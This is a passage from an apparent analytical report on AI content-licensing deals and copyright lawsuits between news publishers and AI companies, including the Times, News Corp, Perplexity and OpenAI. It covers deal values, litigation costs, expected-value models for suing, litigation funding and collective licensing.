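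Neither Amazon nor the Times announced the price. To Vima's *Amazon to pay New York Times at least $20 million a year*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, puts it at $20 million to $25 million a year, paid in cash. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Cash makes the deal easier to value than some others, such as Axios's deal with OpenAI. Axios discloses that OpenAI helps fund its expansion into four cities and gives it AI tools.

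By the Journal's figures, Amazon's annual payments to the Times are 1.5 to 1.9 times what the paper spent on AI litigation in 2025. If the payments began when the deal was announced and accrued evenly, they totaled $30 million to $38 million by the end of November 2026, about the same as the $36.7 million in litigation costs the Times had recorded by September. Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026) reported that Meredith Kopit Levien, the chief executive, still put the legal bill at $20 million three weeks after Sulzberger's speech.

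The Times published nearly half a million works in 2025, so Amazon pays at most about $50 for each new work, even if none of the payment is for the archive. Statutory damages for copyright infringement are ordinarily at least $750 per work, and Anthropic's settlement with book authors came to about $3,109 per work. Part of the gap arises because Congress set statutory damages partly to deter copying, and because Amazon is licensing in bulk for only a few years. But the gap helps explain why a publisher with a large registered archive might prefer to risk a lawsuit.

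### Why the Times says it can do both

Kopit Levien told her staff that the Amazon deal was consistent with the principle that good journalism is worth paying for. In her note, quoted by the radio station KTIK, she described a "deliberate approach" to having the paper's work valued properly, through commercial deals or by enforcing its rights. The deal doesn't conflict with the lawsuit, because a copyright owner can choose who uses its work and on what terms, and Amazon's licence gives OpenAI no permission to use it.

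Many other publishers also license their work to some AI companies while suing others. The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico, have deals with OpenAI, and all three or their subsidiaries have sued Cohere. CNN licenses its work to Meta and is suing Perplexity. USA Today's owner has deals with Meta and Perplexity and is suing OpenAI.

A licence can also help in court. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York held that an oil company's photocopying of journal articles for its researchers was not fair use, partly because publishers already sold permission to photocopy. The court said judges should count lost licence fees against fair use when a market for such licences exists or is likely to develop. Judge Stein has to follow that decision. Amazon's contract covers training, so the Times can cite it as evidence of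 a market for training licences.

OpenAI can answer that Amazon may be paying mainly for live summaries. It can also point out that ten years of licence fees at Amazon's price of $25 million a year would come to $250 million, far below the billions the Times is claiming. The Times can avoid that comparison by choosing statutory damages, but only for works it registered in time.

### News Corp's deals with OpenAI and Meta

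On 22 May 2024, five months after the Times sued OpenAI, News Corp licensed its newspapers to the company. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) lists the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Australian and the London Times among the titles. OpenAI can show their articles in answers to users and use new and archived articles to improve its products. The deal does not cover News Corp's other businesses, such as the book publisher HarperCollins.

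In March 2026 News Corp signed a second large deal, with Meta. *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026) reported that Meta can retrieve new articles from News Corp's American and British titles for its users, and train on other material such as archives. Both companies confirmed the deal but would not discuss its terms, according to TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*.

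| Publisher and AI company | Year signed | Reported value | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | 2023 | At least $25 million to $30 million over three years | $8 million to $10 million |
| News Corp and OpenAI | 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | More than $50 million |
| The Times and Amazon | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | $20 million to $25 million |
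| News Corp and Meta | 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Up to $50 million |

All four values come from the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. The Journal's reporters may be well placed to learn what News Corp is paid, but News Corp also benefits if other AI companies believe the going rate is high.

Dow Jones and News Corp's newspaper division together had revenue of about $4.7 billion in the year to June 2026. Each of News Corp's two deals is therefore worth roughly 1% of its news revenue, and the Journal put Amazon's payment at nearly 1% of the Times's revenue. At the same rate, a newsroom with revenue of $2 million would get $20,000 a year from each AI company. That would pay for 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $1,000 an hour, which might not be enough to negotiate the contract.

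Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, calls his approach "woo and sue". He told shareholders in November 2026 that the company works with AI businesses that respect its content and takes action against those it believes steal it (Walen 2026, *News Corp Reports Record Revenue, 42% Free Cash Flow Jump*). On a call with investors that August, he had said News Corp was in "advanced discussions" with several more companies. He also warned on the call that customers of AI companies that take its work could face legal trouble too (Katz 2026, *News Corp CEO Warns of ‘Slimy Sea of AI Slop’*).

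### Dow Jones v. Perplexity

Dow Jones and the New York Post sued Perplexity in Manhattan in October 2024, five months after News Corp's deal with OpenAI. Perplexity's search engine looks up web pages and writes an answer from them, so the case is largely about live retrieval, which Wikimedia thought was probably not fair use in OpenAI's case. Perplexity told users they could "skip the links", a slogan the Times quotes in its own suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026). The slogan makes it harder for Perplexity to deny that its answers replace visits to news sites.

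Perplexity first argued that the case did not belong in New York. In August 2025, Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss it or send it to California, Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) reported. By then, the publishers had spent ten months getting past the question of where the case belonged, which was unrelated to copyright.

The two sides then fought over evidence, much as the Times and OpenAI had. Perplexity resisted an inspection of its source code and wanted the document search to start in October 2022, when it says it conceived its product, instead of January 2022. In April 2026 the judge rejected its complaint about the burden and ordered it to hand over seven more months of users' activity logs, Moreno (2026) reported for Law360. In July she gave the publishers access to two founders' personal email. There was evidence that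 they had used those accounts for company business, and she noted that they seemed to have difficulty remembering this, according to MLex's *Dow Jones, NYP Holdings win access to Perplexity AI founders' personal emails* (2026).

Under the last schedule reported in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026* (2026), the parties had until 20 July to finish fact discovery and until 19 October to finish expert discovery. If they kept to it, the case is now ready for summary judgment motions, two years after it began.

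News Corp has hired expensive lawyers, including a team led by William Barr, a former US attorney general, and three partners from the large firm Jenner & Block. Perplexity replaced its lawyers with a team from Quinn Emanuel, another large firm. Judge Failla declined to treat the Times's and the Chicago Tribune's suits against Perplexity as related to News Corp's, so the three cases are before different judges in the same court, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World noted. The publishers can still cooperate, but they cannot count on the shared timetable and evidence that reduce costs in the OpenAI litigation.

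### Which publishers get offers

In December 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University launched a tracker of deals and disputes, announced in Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). By June 2026, the tracker listed 146 deals and 23 lawsuits.

The ratio is only a rough guide to what publishers do, because one contract can cover a whole chain and one lawsuit can have 35 plaintiffs. Counts of deals also vary widely. In *Platforms and Publishers*, Brown had already confirmed 100 deals, covering 704 news brands, by February 2025. *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list by the public relations firm Everything-PR that was updated in late November 2026, has just over 40, and both parties have confirmed only a minority of them.

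The publishers with known deals are mostly national newspapers, news agencies, magazine groups and large chains. A local paper may have a deal because its owner signed one, while an independent paper of the same size has to find a buyer itself. Reach, which publishes many British local papers as well as the Mirror and the Express, agreed in 2026 to let Amazon use its work in return for usage-based payments.

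Sulzberger told publishers in Marseille that AI companies had used the work of many smaller news organisations but offered them nothing. One reason not to make an offer is that negotiating with a weekly may cost almost as much as negotiating with a chain, for far fewer articles. A small paper also poses little legal threat, especially if it has not registered its copyrights. Columbia Journalism Review concluded that the vast majority of news publishers lack the means for either a formal deal or a lawsuit.

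Some companies are trying to reduce the cost of dealing with small publishers. Microsoft has been developing a marketplace that pays publishers when AI products use their work, and start-ups such as TollBit have built others. Perplexity set up a $42.5 million pool in October 2025 and said it would divide the money according to how often people and its software used each outlet's work. Such a formula avoids individual negotiations, but it will probably send most of the money to outlets that already have large audiences.

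Sulzberger advised publishers to check offers against fair value and warned that AI companies have "extraordinary leverage" because they have already taken the work and intend to keep using it. He estimated that less than half of 1% of private AI investment in the United States goes to the people and companies whose work supplies the data. That investment reached nearly $350 billion in 2025, so their share would be less than $1.75 billion a year. The four deals in the table total at most about $135 million a year, or 0.04% of the investment, though the terms of many other deals are secret.

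A publisher can judge a licensing offer better by comparing it with the revenue it loses to AI than with total AI investment, most of which pays for computers and power. Amazon's fee is worth it to the Times if Amazon's products reduce the newspaper's revenue by less than about 1%. For a paper that depends on visits from search engines, a payment equal to 1% of revenue might fall far short of its losses.

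In October 2026 the Times also joined SPUR, a coalition of publishers that wants common standards for AI licences (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Common standards could help small publishers by sparing them from drafting their own contracts, but AI companies could still choose not to buy licences.

### Whether lawsuits raise licence prices

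Publishers often argue that AI companies pay for news only because they might otherwise lose in court. If that is right, the Times's litigation has helped every publisher with a deal, including News Corp, which has not sued OpenAI.

The timing of the deals gives the argument some support. Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) records that OpenAI had reportedly offered some publishers only $1 million to $5 million a year. Within five months of the Times's complaint, OpenAI had signed the Financial Times, the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith and News Corp, the last for more than $50 million a year. Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024) described a run of such agreements within a few weeks that spring. But News Corp had far more to sell than most publishers, so its price doesn't show that OpenAI was paying more for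 the same work. OpenAI had also signed the Associated Press and Axel Springer before the Times sued, so it didn't need an actual lawsuit to make deals, though it may already have been worried about one.

Folha, a Brazilian newspaper, sued OpenAI and then settled in 2026 by signing a commercial agreement. Tobitt also reports that CNN sued Perplexity, and a group of Danish publishers sued OpenAI, after negotiations had failed. In those cases the lawsuit was part of the bargaining. The terms of Folha's settlement are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it got a better price than it could have had before suing.

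Executives and the trade press make the same connection. Thomson's slogan implies that suing some companies makes others more willing to pay. After the court unsealed OpenAI's and Microsoft's internal messages in September 2026, Davies and Guaglione wrote that the material could strengthen publishers in licensing talks. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) features Rob Kelly, who tracks the deals and thinks OpenAI may settle with the Times. These are all opinions, and Thomson's company sells licenses. An AI company that paid to avoid a lawsuit would probably not admit it, because other publishers would then threaten to sue.

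AI companies may instead be paying for fresh news and easy access to it. A model trained last year doesn't contain this morning's news, and publishers can block the bots that collect their articles or put the articles behind a paywall. A contract gives the AI company a reliable supply and permission to quote. Kelly finds that training is becoming a smaller part of the deals, which fits this explanation. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft agreed to pay Nine, an Australian publisher, for headlines, snippets and summaries to show in Copilot, and to send readers to Nine's sites for the full story, according to AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026).

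Meta's behaviour is the best evidence for the rival explanation. In June 2025 it won the California case over training on authors' books. It then signed deals with CNN, Fox News, Le Monde, USA Today and others before the end of the year, and with News Corp the following March, according to AdNews' *News Corp and Meta in $50 Million AI content deal* (2026). If Meta had paid only because it feared losing over training, it would have had less reason to pay after it won. Anthropic also fits the litigation argument poorly. It agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies, yet in June 2026 Sulzberger said it was still unwilling to pay for the journalism it uses.

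Neither example is conclusive, because Meta's victory did not cover live retrieval. If Meta had used News Corp's new articles in its answers without a licence, it could have faced a suit like the one against Perplexity. Easy access also depends partly on whether selling scraped articles is legal. If it is, an AI company can get much of what it needs without asking the publisher. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reported that in November 2026 the Times and a group of regional papers accused Brave, which runs a browser and a search engine, of being a "dealer" that scrapes news and sells it to AI companies.

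AI companies most likely pay for current news because they want the news itself, and pay more because they risk being sued. How much more is unknown. The largest publishers have both the most useful news and the most money for lawyers, so either explanation fits the pattern of which publishers got deals.

### What a fair use ruling for OpenAI would do to prices

The effect of a ruling would depend on which uses it covered. Suppose a newspaper's work is worth $30 million a year to an AI company, $10 million for training and $20 million for live answers. Taking the work without a licence for either purpose would cost the company an extra $5 million a year, because the paper blocks its bots and the company would have to find the articles elsewhere. While the law is unsettled, the company also expects unlicensed use to cost $15 million a year in legal fees and possible damages. The most it would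 pay for a licence is therefore $20 million a year. The table shows how a ruling would change that limit, assuming the company will not use the work in a way a court has found unlawful.

| Ruling | Most the company would pay per year |
|---|---|
| None yet | $20 million |
| Training and live answers are both fair use | $5 million |
| Training is fair use, but live answers are not | $25 million |
| Neither is fair use | $30 million |

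A complete victory for OpenAI would remove most of the price in this example. After a split ruling, a licence for training alone would be worth only the $5 million the AI company saves by not having to find the articles elsewhere. But the total would rise, because the company would have to buy permission for live answers or stop giving them. The real price would be lower than these limits if the company could get similar news from another publisher, or could report the facts without copying anyone's wording.

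Existing contracts would soften the effect of an OpenAI victory. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI should run until 2029, and its agreement with Meta until at least then, so both companies would keep paying News Corp unless the contracts allow an early exit. Amazon would also keep paying the Times for the rest of their contract. If publishers won, those long agreements might look underpriced. A small paper without a contract has no such protection against an OpenAI victory, and AI companies that had never made it an offer might no longer have any legal reason to make one.

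## Who can afford to sue, and when it pays

Of the eleven cases in the table below, only the authors' class action against Anthropic has brought the plaintiffs any money. Thomson Reuters has won its rulings, but the company it sued has closed. The table shows the cases as of early December 2026. Where plaintiffs have not disclosed who pays their lawyers, it lists the most likely arrangement.

| Plaintiff and defendant | Who pays | Type of claim | Registered works | Result so far |
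|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft | The Times | Infringement | Yes | Awaiting a fair use ruling |
| Daily News group v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Probably their owner | Infringement and removal of copyright information | Yes | First eight papers await a fair use ruling |
| 35 local publishers v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Probably their lawyers, on contingency | Removal of copyright information; infringement for five of them | Five publishers | Judge has asked why the case should not wait |
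| Canadian publishers v. OpenAI | Probably the publishers | Infringement, technical barriers and terms of use | Not needed | Ontario court will hear the case |
| Raw Story v. OpenAI | Probably its lawyers, on contingency | Removal of copyright information | None claimed | Revived on appeal |
| The Intercept v. OpenAI | Probably its lawyers, on contingency | Removal of copyright information | None claimed | Awaiting summary judgment |
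| Center for Investigative Reporting v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Probably its lawyers, on contingency | Infringement and removal of copyright information | Some | Awaiting summary judgment |
| Book authors v. Anthropic | Their lawyers, on contingency | Downloading pirated books | All 482,460 | $1.5 billion settlement |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (London) | Getty | Infringement and trade marks | Not needed | Lost on copyright and appealed |
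| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Thomson Reuters | Infringement | Yes | Won, and won again on appeal |
| Dow Jones and the New York Post v. Perplexity | News Corp | Infringement | Yes | No fair use ruling reported |

The large companies pay for their own cases, while the small newsrooms almost certainly depend on lawyers willing to carry the cost.

### What a copyright suit normally costs

A copyright suit usually costs much less than the Times's has. The American Intellectual Property Law Association surveys intellectual property lawyers about what their cases cost. Its *Report of the Economic Survey* (2025) gives these medians for a copyright infringement suit in 2024.

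| Amount at stake | Cost through discovery and motions | Cost through trial and any appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $1 million | $105,000 | $125,000 |
| $1 million to $10 million | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| $10 million to $25 million | $350,000 | $450,000 |
| $25 million or more | $325,000 | $600,000 |

The Times has probably spent about 55 times the highest of these figures suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and the case has not yet gone to trial.

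The survey is an unreliable benchmark for large cases. Its median cost for suits with at least $25 million at stake was $6.75 million in the 2020 edition, $1.35 million two years later and $600,000 in the latest one. Big copyright cases can hardly have become 90% cheaper in four years, especially as the average hourly rate rose by a quarter between the last two surveys, to $525. Only 34 lawyers supplied the latest averages for copyright suits, and two in five of all respondents worked at firms with five or fewer intellectual property specialists. Lawyers at firms with 100 or more specialists charged $797 an hour on average, close to the $788 average for the authors' lawyers in the Anthropic case. The Times has spent about five times even the 2020 median.

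The lower rows are more believable, and they describe disputes a local paper is more likely to have, such as one with a website that reposts its stories. A small newsroom would be hurt by a $125,000 bill but could perhaps raise the money. A suit against an AI company costs more mainly because of the evidence, which can mean searching twenty million conversations, a step that isn't needed to find out whether a website reposted an article.

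### Whether most newsrooms can sue

The Times has spent between $3 million and $5 million on AI litigation in each of the last four quarters, or $12 million to $20 million a year at that rate. The table compares that annual cost with the budgets of a hypothetical nonprofit and four publishers that are suing OpenAI. It assumes each employee costs $100,000 a year, including overheads, and leaves out freelancers and printing.

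| Publisher | Employees | Assumed annual budget | A year of the Times's legal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rye Media Partners | 3 | $300,000 | 40 to 67 times the budget |
| Hypothetical nonprofit newsroom | 5 | $500,000 | 24 to 40 times |
| New York Amsterdam News | 18 | $1.8 million | 7 to 11 times |
| The New Mexican | 150 | $15 million | 80% to 133% |
| The Ogden Newspapers | 1,400 | $140 million | 9% to 14% |

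The nonprofit would spend its whole annual budget in 9 to 15 days and have to explain to its donors why money they gave for reporting had gone to lawyers. Ogden could pay in theory, but the case would take about a tenth of its budget every year, with no certain end.

Sulzberger was right that most news organisations can't pay for a case like his, but they can still sue. The four real publishers in the table did so 23 days after his speech, together with 31 others. Filing a complaint in federal court takes a few hundred dollars in fees and the lawyers' time to write it. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in U.S. Intellectual Property Litigation* puts the number of American copyright cases over generative AI at nearly 100. Axios was more exact than Sulzberger about the limit when it wrote that few news companies have the resources for precedent-setting cases against the technology giants.

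Pursuing a lawsuit to judgment is much harder than filing one. Andrew Bagley, who publishes three weeklies in Arkansas, filed an antitrust suit against Google, and the owners of dozens of other newspapers joined him. They blamed Google's monopolies for lost profits, higher costs and lost licensing fees. A federal judge in Washington dismissed the case on 20 March 2026. Dudley (2026), in *Publishers lose Google case, for now*, thought the result "doesn't bode well" for publishers who hope courts will level the playing field. Raw Story lasted longer, but it has needed almost three years to establish that it has the right to sue OpenAI.

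A small publisher can keep a lawsuit going if its lawyers work on contingency, larger plaintiffs obtain most of the evidence and the judge pauses its case while they do. All of that may be true of the 35 local publishers. These conditions keep their bills low but leave them waiting on other plaintiffs' cases, and some may not survive the wait. Branko Brkic, the former editor-in-chief of South Africa's Daily Maverick, wrote in The Nerve that a court decision "will mean zero if you are dead". Sulzberger said an American newspaper closes every three days. At that rate, more than 350 have closed since the Times sued OpenAI.

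### A test of whether a suit pays

A publisher deciding whether to sue can estimate what the case would bring on average:

**Average result = (chance of winning × recovery) + gain in licence income − own costs − (chance of losing × the other side's costs that it would have to pay)**

The recovery is what the publisher keeps after its lawyers or investors take their share. The gain in licence income includes only payments AI companies would not have made without the suit, and it can be negative if suing drives away a buyer. The last term is usually zero in the United States, though a court can order the loser of a copyright case to pay the winner's legal fees.

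The three publishers below are hypothetical. Their chances of winning are guesses, because no appeals court has ruled on fair use for a chatbot.

| | Publisher the size of the Times | Regional newspaper group | Small website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Infringement | Infringement, 20,000 articles registered in time | Removal of copyright information from 5,000 articles |
| Chance of winning | 30% | 30% | 15% |
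| Recovery | $300 million | $15 million | $8.3 million after the lawyers' third |
| Gain in licence income | $25 million | $1 million | None |
| Own costs | $60 million | $6 million, as one of five sharing a case | $100,000 in staff time and expenses |
| Average result | $55 million gain | $500,000 loss | $1.15 million gain |

For the largest publisher, the result depends heavily on how much it would recover. With a 10% chance of winning, it would lose $5 million on average, and with a 50% chance it would gain $115 million. But if the court counted each daily edition as a single work and the publisher's share came to $30 million, it would lose $26 million on average. If it recovered $2 billion, it would gain $565 million on average. The news plaintiffs' possible minimum awards against OpenAI vary even more, from $54 million to $8.1 billion, depending mostly on how the court counts their works.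 The counting question gets much less public attention than fair use, but it matters about as much for a publisher this size.

Whether the regional group would make money by suing depends on how many other publishers share the cost. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per article, its 20,000 articles would bring $15 million, so a solo suit costing $22 million would lose money even if the group were certain to win. At the $3,109 per work that Anthropic agreed to pay authors, a solo suit would still lose about $2.3 million on average. As one of 35 publishers, with costs of $2.6 million, the group would gain $2.9 million even at the minimum award. These figures assume that the court counts each article as a separate work. If it counted editions instead, the group would receive only about $100,000, and the case would not be worthwhile however many publishers shared the cost.

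The suit looks like a good bet for the small website, which risks $100,000 for a chance at millions. But if its lawyers expect to spend $2 million on the case, they should refuse it, because a 15% chance of a $4.2 million fee is worth only about $625,000 to them. If they can use evidence that larger publishers have already obtained and keep their own costs to $500,000, they come out slightly ahead. If the court treated the removal of all that copyright information as one violation, the minimum award would be $2,500, and nobody would take the case.

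A loser-pays rule would change these results a great deal. Suppose the AI company spends $20 million and a losing publisher has to cover 60% of that, or $12 million. On average, this risk would cost each of the two larger publishers $8.4 million, and the website $10.2 million if it sues alone. The rule would not hurt the largest publisher on average, because it would recover 60% of its own $60 million in costs if it won, which more than makes up for the risk. The regional group could bear the risk only by sharing it. The website could not pay $12 million, so a single defeat would close it.

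The average result also doesn't show how much a publisher could lose. A company with more than $1 billion in cash can lose $60 million and carry on. But if losing would force a regional group to close two of its papers, it might reasonably refuse to sue even when the average result is a gain.

### Who else gains or loses from a precedent

The test counts only the publisher's own gains, but a ruling affects many other publishers. If the Times wins on appeal, the decision will bind every federal trial court in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and judges elsewhere will probably take it seriously. A Vermont weekly that has never paid a copyright lawyer could cite it in a complaint or in licence talks with an AI company.

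Economists call this the free-rider problem. Suppose an appeal costs $10 million, has a 30% chance of success and, if it succeeded, would raise the licence income of 1,000 publishers by $100,000 each. The appeal is worth $30 million to them together but only $30,000 to each, so none would pay for it alone and each would rather somebody else did. Publishers therefore bring fewer of these cases than would be good for them as a group, unless one of them has enough at stake to pay the whole cost itself, as the Times does.

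The same reasoning gives an AI company a motive to settle with that publisher. A defendant that fears a bad precedent may offer more than the publisher's own claim is worth, because a settlement also prevents a ruling that others could use against it. The Times would then be well paid, while the Vermont weekly would get nothing. Brkic complained in June that thirty months of litigation had created no precedent for the rest of the news media. If the Times settled, this case would never create one.

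Smaller plaintiffs can also set precedents. The 30 local publishers that can sue only over missing copyright information now benefit from Raw Story's appeal without paying for it.

A defeat for the Times would also affect other publishers. Those that took no part in its case could still sue, but if the New York appeals court held that training on news is fair use, trial judges there would have to apply that rule to them too. To win, a small publisher would have to persuade a judge, at its own expense, that its facts were different.

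That might be especially unfair to local papers, because the Times's growing revenue makes it a poor test case for market harm. A weekly with better evidence of losses might have to argue against a rule that a court made after looking at the Times's accounts. Few of the other publishers that a defeat would hurt can claim to be as resilient as the Times. When Axios asked Meredith Kopit Levien, the Times's chief executive, what she would do if the paper lost, she said it had worked hard "to build resilience" to changes in technology.

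Nor is it safe for a publisher to wait for the Times to win before filing, because of the three-year deadline.

### Whether publishers are suing over the right thing

Some critics think the claim over training is weak, and the Justice Department and two California judges have taken OpenAI's position or a similar one. Publishers can cite the ruling against Ross and the unsealed messages about substitution, but they still face the problem that most of what a chatbot writes doesn't copy any article. The claim over live answers looks stronger, for the reasons Wikimedia gave in its brief.

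A narrower claim is easier to win but worth less. If the largest publisher in the example had a 50% chance of recovering $60 million over live answers, it would lose $5 million on average by starting such a case, assuming the same costs and licence income. Once it had spent $33 million, though, it could not get that money back by stopping. With $27 million of costs still to come, it would gain $28 million on average by continuing. The Times's suit may therefore be worth continuing now, even if critics are right that it was a poor investment in December 2023.

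Reporters rely on fair use when they quote a leaked memo or a rival's scoop, so a broad ruling against OpenAI might also be used against newspapers. The risk seems small, because quoting a few lines in a news story does not replace the original, whereas the publishers accuse OpenAI of replacing their work.

Another objection is that publishers have lost more money to Google than to chatbots. By Sulzberger's own account, newspapers' advertising revenue has fallen by 80% over two decades. Most of that happened before ChatGPT existed, so no verdict against OpenAI would bring it back. He replies that AI could do even more damage than the earlier changes, because search engines at least sent readers to news sites. He cited a study that found AI products refer readers at a rate 96% lower than Google search. Lawsuits against Google and against AI companies address different losses, so a publisher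 with enough money has good reason to bring both, as USA Today's owner is doing.

Brkic supports Sulzberger's fight but wants him to go further. He thinks the big publishers wasted years on private victories while the industry shrank. In his article he noted that the Times earns in a year what Google's parent company takes in every three days, and he called for a plan that thousands of newsrooms could sign up to. Sulzberger did ask publishers to join together, and his paper has since joined the licensing coalition SPUR. But the Times opposed combining the newspapers' court cases with the authors' cases. The cases were combined anyway, and smaller publishers now get much of their evidence from the combined proceedings.

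### When somebody else pays

USA Today Co. shows how outside money can keep an expensive case going. The company, then called Gannett, sued Google in June 2023, accusing it of monopolising the technology that sells advertising space on websites. 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026) reported that the company's other income for the third quarter included "Google litigation reimbursements", but did not name the payer or give the amount.

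The payer is most likely a litigation funder, though insurers sometimes reimburse legal costs and plaintiffs who share experts may repay one another. Google is probably not the payer, because it has not lost this case. Investors should know who is paying, because a funder would take a share of the winnings, unlike a co-plaintiff repaying its half of an expert's bill.

The company badly needs the help. Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%* reported a net loss of $4.6 million for the quarter, and 24/7 Wall St. put the company's debt at $952.9 million. Its digital advertising brought in $80.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, 3% less than a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *USA Today Co makes more money from AI than ads*. The company values the losses it is suing over at $901 million through 2024, which is about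 eleven times that quarter's digital advertising revenue and more than its market value in November. US antitrust law triples a winner's damages, so the award could reach $2.7 billion. Even if a funder took 30%, the company would keep about $1.9 billion.

Publishers' advertising claims against Google are unusually attractive to investors because a federal judge in Virginia has already found, in a case brought by the government, that Google illegally monopolised two advertising markets. Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026) reported that Judge Kevin Castel in New York then allowed USA Today Co., the Daily Mail's owner and a class of about 5,000 publishers to take their damages claims to juries. Most members of the class have done nothing beyond selling advertising through Google, and the class can seek about $1.7 billion, or an average of $340,000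 per publisher before tripling.

Even this case will not go to trial until 5 April 2027, nearly four years after Gannett sued, and Google may get the trial postponed. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reported that the publishers opposed Google's request for a pause while it appeals against the Virginia ruling. Many funding contracts give the investor a larger share the longer the case lasts, so delay can cost a funded plaintiff money.

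AI copyright claims are harder to fund because no government has already proved the case, fair use could defeat most of a claim at once, and nobody knows how a court will count the works. As a rule of thumb, funders look for a likely award of about ten times what they put in, so a suit that costs $22 million would need a realistic prospect of $220 million. Even the largest publisher in the earlier example would fall short, because its $300 million recovery is only five times its costs. The regional group's $15 million claim would support a budget of $1.5 million, which is less than its share of the costs in a case with 34 others.

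### What would make enforcement cheaper

Sulzberger wants legislators to make AI companies disclose how they use news. If a developer had to publish which pages it had trained on, publishers could skip much of the searching that the Times's lawyers did in a locked room in San Francisco. If that saved a quarter of $20 million in legal work that plaintiffs can share, a publisher suing alone would save $5 million, and each of 35 suing together would save about $143,000.

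Existing disclosure laws are too vague to show a publisher which of its articles an AI developer copied. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, including the web domains they used most, and a California law requires a general description of the datasets. A local paper might learn from such a summary that a developer had copied its site, but not which articles it took. The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate, would help more by letting copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had trained on their work. Even then, a publisher would need server records to find out how often a chatbot uses its articles in live answers. Disclosure also makes a claim cheaper to prove but no more likely to succeed, because it doesn't settle whether the copying was fair use.

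Collective licensing could spare publishers from going to court. Songwriters have long let organisations such as ASCAP license their music in bulk and divide the fees, because no songwriter could negotiate with every bar and radio station. A similar body for news could license the work of thousands of local sites to an AI company in one contract. If it collected $100 million a year for 3,000 publishers, they would get about $33,000 each on average, though a formula based on readership would give the smallest much less.

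American publishers have to be careful about how they bargain collectively, since competitors that agree on a price can break antitrust law. Bills that would have let them bargain jointly with technology platforms have failed in Congress. After Canada passed its Online News Act in 2023, Google agreed to pay news organisations C$100 million a year, while Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada and paid nothing. An AI company could respond as Meta did by dropping news from its live answers. Removing what a model has already learned would be much harder, but the company only has to pay for that if training requires permission. Collective bargaining lowers the cost of making a deal, but something else, probably a court, has to give the AI company a reason to want one.

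The United States already has a cheap tribunal for small copyright disputes, the Copyright Claims Board, which opened in 2022. A claimant pays $100 in fees, needs no lawyer and can appear by video. The board can award up to $15,000 per work and $30,000 per case. It can also award statutory damages of up to $7,500 per work and $15,000 per case for works registered too late to qualify for such damages in court, which would help many of the publishers that missed the registration deadline.

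But the defendant can refuse to take part, and then the claimant has to go to federal court. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse. If it accepted 35 claims and lost them all at the maximum, it would owe about $1 million, but it would also have encouraged thousands more. The board cannot hear claims over removed copyright information, so a newsroom like Raw Story could not use it without first registering its work. Congress could raise the cap fairly easily, but making the process compulsory would be harder because the Constitution gives both sides a right to a jury in copyright cases that seek damages. For now, the board is mostly useful against a small website that has reposted a newspaper's articles and would rather pay a few thousand dollars than hire a lawyer.
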